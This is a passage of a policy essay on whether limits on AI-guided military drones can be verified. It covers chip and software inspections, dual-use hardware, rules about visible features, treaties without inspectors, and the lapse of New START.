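A drone's owner could cover its camera and radio during an inspection, much as the Soviet side shielded most of its missile from the X-ray machine at Votkinsk. But inspectors at Votkinsk needed only the length of one rocket stage to identify a banned missile, whereas a chip isn't enough to identify an illegal drone. The owner would be taking a risk for an inspection that might not show whether the drone is legal. Inspecting the software could show more, but the software is what the owner most wants to hide.

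Coe and Vaynman's argument applies more to some weapons than to others. A bomb-release controller that only checks signatures contains few secrets, which is why Mittelsteadt's verification zones are promising. The owner would have to design the drone that way first. This would let a state accept inspections without revealing much, but it has no reason to do so if it expects to refuse them.

### Chips that everyone uses

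Unlike the SS-20 missile, the hardware and software in AI weapons can also have civilian uses. The Jetson computers in Russian drones are also used in factories and student robots, and a model that finds trucks for a drone could count traffic for a city.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe argue that states can still reach arms control agreements on a technology with civilian uses, depending on how easily inspectors can tell the military version from the civilian one and how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. Agreements are hardest when the two versions look alike and the technology is widespread, because inspectors then have to look more closely, and doing so reveals many things besides what they are checking.

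Inspectors who find an Nvidia Jetson computer in an AI-guided drone need to know what it does, so they ask for its software. That software may share navigation code with a cruise missile, so inspecting a cheap drone could help a rival defend against the more expensive missile. Inspectors looking for hidden drones would also have to visit civilian companies that make robots or camera equipment. Those companies have trade secrets to protect and did not agree to any limits.

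| | Technology in few places | Technology used widely |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognise | SS-20 missile | Large armed drone with bomb bays |
| Military version hard to recognise | Custom military chip | Jetson running a target detector |

The examples in this table are not Vaynman and Volpe's, and some are debatable, but they show that the choice of rule matters. States cannot make the Jetson less common, but they can write a rule about something easier to recognise.

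### How much doubt is too much

A random search of 45 drones in a fleet of 1,000 would probably expose an owner who had altered 50 of them, but probably not one who had altered 10. Governments can therefore use the same calculation to argue for or against the treaty. Which side is right depends on how dangerous ten altered drones are and how much the government trusts their owner.

In *The Politics of Verification* (1999), a study of the negotiations over nuclear test bans, Nancy Gallagher argues that how much doubt a state can tolerate is a political choice, so better instruments do not necessarily end the dispute. In 1963, American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The United States had come down to seven visits, and the Soviet Union would not go above three. Seismologists could not have shown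 that seven were enough and three were too few. The two governments then agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, and left underground tests legal.

For a chip search, negotiators would have to agree in advance on how many drones to open and what to do about an unexplained chip. They would also have to persuade their parliaments to approve the treaty. Opponents could easily criticize a chip search that misses detectors running on ordinary processors, even if the treaty's supporters had never claimed that the search would catch everything.

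Altmann complains that opponents of a treaty sometimes use unverifiability as a pretext. No inspection can provide certainty, so a government that wants no treaty can safely demand it. The demand can also be sincere, because a state that obeys a ban while its rival cheats may lose soldiers. A government is probably sincere if it names a probability of detection that it would accept and helps pay for verification research.

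In September 2026, however, neither the United States nor Russia mentioned the difficulty of verification, even as a pretext. Russia said it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, and it would presumably say the same even if inspectors had a perfect drone scanner. Better inspection methods won't persuade a government that wants the weapons, though they might win over governments that want limits but fear cheating.

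Daley (2026) argues that these problems make one another worse. The drone's owner, for example, might fear exposure and let inspectors read only the labels on the chips. Since the same chips have innocent uses, the labels would leave a lot of doubt. Politicians who dislike that doubt would demand access to the software, which would give the owner even more reason to refuse.

States might also be able to reverse the process. A state could invite a rival to inspect an obsolete drone, which has few secrets left. If that went well, both would know more about what a real inspection would expose, and they might then agree to a slightly more intrusive inspection.

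### Rules about visible features

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre examine why some past limits on weapons held and others failed. States have to want the limit, which depends on how useful the weapon is compared with how horrible or destabilising they think it is. The limit also has to be workable. A simple, clear rule is easier to keep than a complicated one, and states need a way to check whether others are keeping it. The number of states that must take part also matters.

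By these standards, a general limit on AI in weapons looks unpromising. AI guidance is useful, dozens of countries could build it, and nobody can see it from outside. Lamberth and Scharre therefore suggest that states could regulate a weapon's easily observed physical features or its behaviour instead of its software. For example, they suggest a ban on all small weaponised drones.

Such a rule would solve most of the problem of opening the drone, because the owner could keep the casing shut and the camera and radio secret. States would also have much less room to dispute what a chip was for. But they would have to give up their remotely operated drones too, only because they could not verify a limit on one function.

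States might more readily accept a narrower rule about visible hardware, such as one requiring any armed drone above a certain weight to have a separate release controller that inspectors can reach without opening the rest of the drone. A drone without one would be illegal regardless of its software. The rule would affect only larger, more expensive drones, whose owners could better afford the redesign, and would leave out the small ones that Russia and Ukraine use most.

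The Red Cross wants a different narrow rule, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The rule is morally clear, but inspectors could not check compliance by looking at the hardware. A detector that recognises trucks usually recognises people too, and the hardware would not show which of them the weapon was allowed to attack.

### Treaties without inspectors

Some arms treaties seem to work without inspections. The Convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It created no inspectorate, but states appear to have largely complied with it. If that is enough for lasers, perhaps the drafters in Geneva can leave inspections out of their instrument too.

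The comparison is encouraging in one respect, because states agreed to ban blinding lasers before armies depended on them, and didn't have to open the case to tell a blinding laser from a rangefinder. The protocol bans only lasers designed to blind, so some lawful lasers can still damage eyes. The experts on autonomous weapons rejected that approach and defined the weapons by what they can do, which closes a loophole but also covers many more weapons.

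Blinding lasers differ from AI guidance in two ways that matter more. Blinding enemy soldiers gives an army little that it couldn't get from guns, so it has little reason to cheat. If it used such lasers widely, hospitals would soon see soldiers with burned retinas. But autonomous drones cause the same fatal injuries as remotely operated ones.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also lacks inspectors, and the temptation to violate it was greater. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a large secret weapons programme for years, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. AI-guided drones are probably closer to this case than to lasers, because violations are easy to hide and the drones have high military value.

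A treaty without inspections could still do some good. It would give officers and engineers a rule to cite when they refused an order, and it would give other states grounds to condemn an attack that investigators had traced to an autonomous drone. Kallenborn wants to use wreckage similarly. Governments seeking these benefits should say that they are building a norm, because an army planning its defences needs to know that nobody is checking whether other states comply.

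### War, and the end of New START

Russia and Ukraine both use AI guidance in their drones because jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Keeping a human in control until the last second would mean losing drones, and letting inspectors examine them could reveal valuable military secrets. Both countries are therefore unlikely to accept either requirement while the war continues.

States that feel threatened have also left a treaty they had accepted. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, withdrew from the landmine ban between December 2025 and February 2026. The ban was clear and covered physical objects, and these states had followed it for years. They left because they wanted mines back. Inspectors could have reported the change but not prevented it.

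History also gives some grounds for hope. Armies used poison gas heavily in the First World War, and seven years after it ended, states signed the 1925 Geneva Protocol banning its use. The protocol had no inspectors either. The armies that fought in Europe in the Second World War held large stocks of gas but did not use them against each other on the battlefield, largely because they feared retaliation. But gas had proved awkward to use and easy to protect against, whereas AI guidance is getting cheaper and better, so armies will probably value it more after this war than before it.

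The wider inspection system has also shrunk. Inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the two governments could not agree to resume them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia have the most experience of inspecting each other's weapons, but they now have no treaty that lets them inspect nuclear missiles, let alone drones.

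The expiry resulted from a breakdown in the political relationship, not in the verification system, so it does not show that inspections fail. It still makes an agreement on drones harder, because governments are losing people who know how to run an inspection. A Russian or American negotiator who proposed drone inspections would also have to explain why a cheap drone should be more open to inspectors than a nuclear missile.

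Engineers can start work before relations improve. At the September meeting, the United States suggested that the experts could form subgroups on specific technical issues, and verification could be one of them. There is a good precedent in Geneva, where a group of scientific experts began meeting in 1976 to work out how to monitor a ban on all nuclear tests. The scientists ran international trials of their seismic network while diplomats were still arguing about whether to have a treaty, and states signed one in 1996. A subgroup on autonomous weapons could start with an obsolete drone, fit it with a separate release controller and a glass box, and invite a team from another country to try to cheat.
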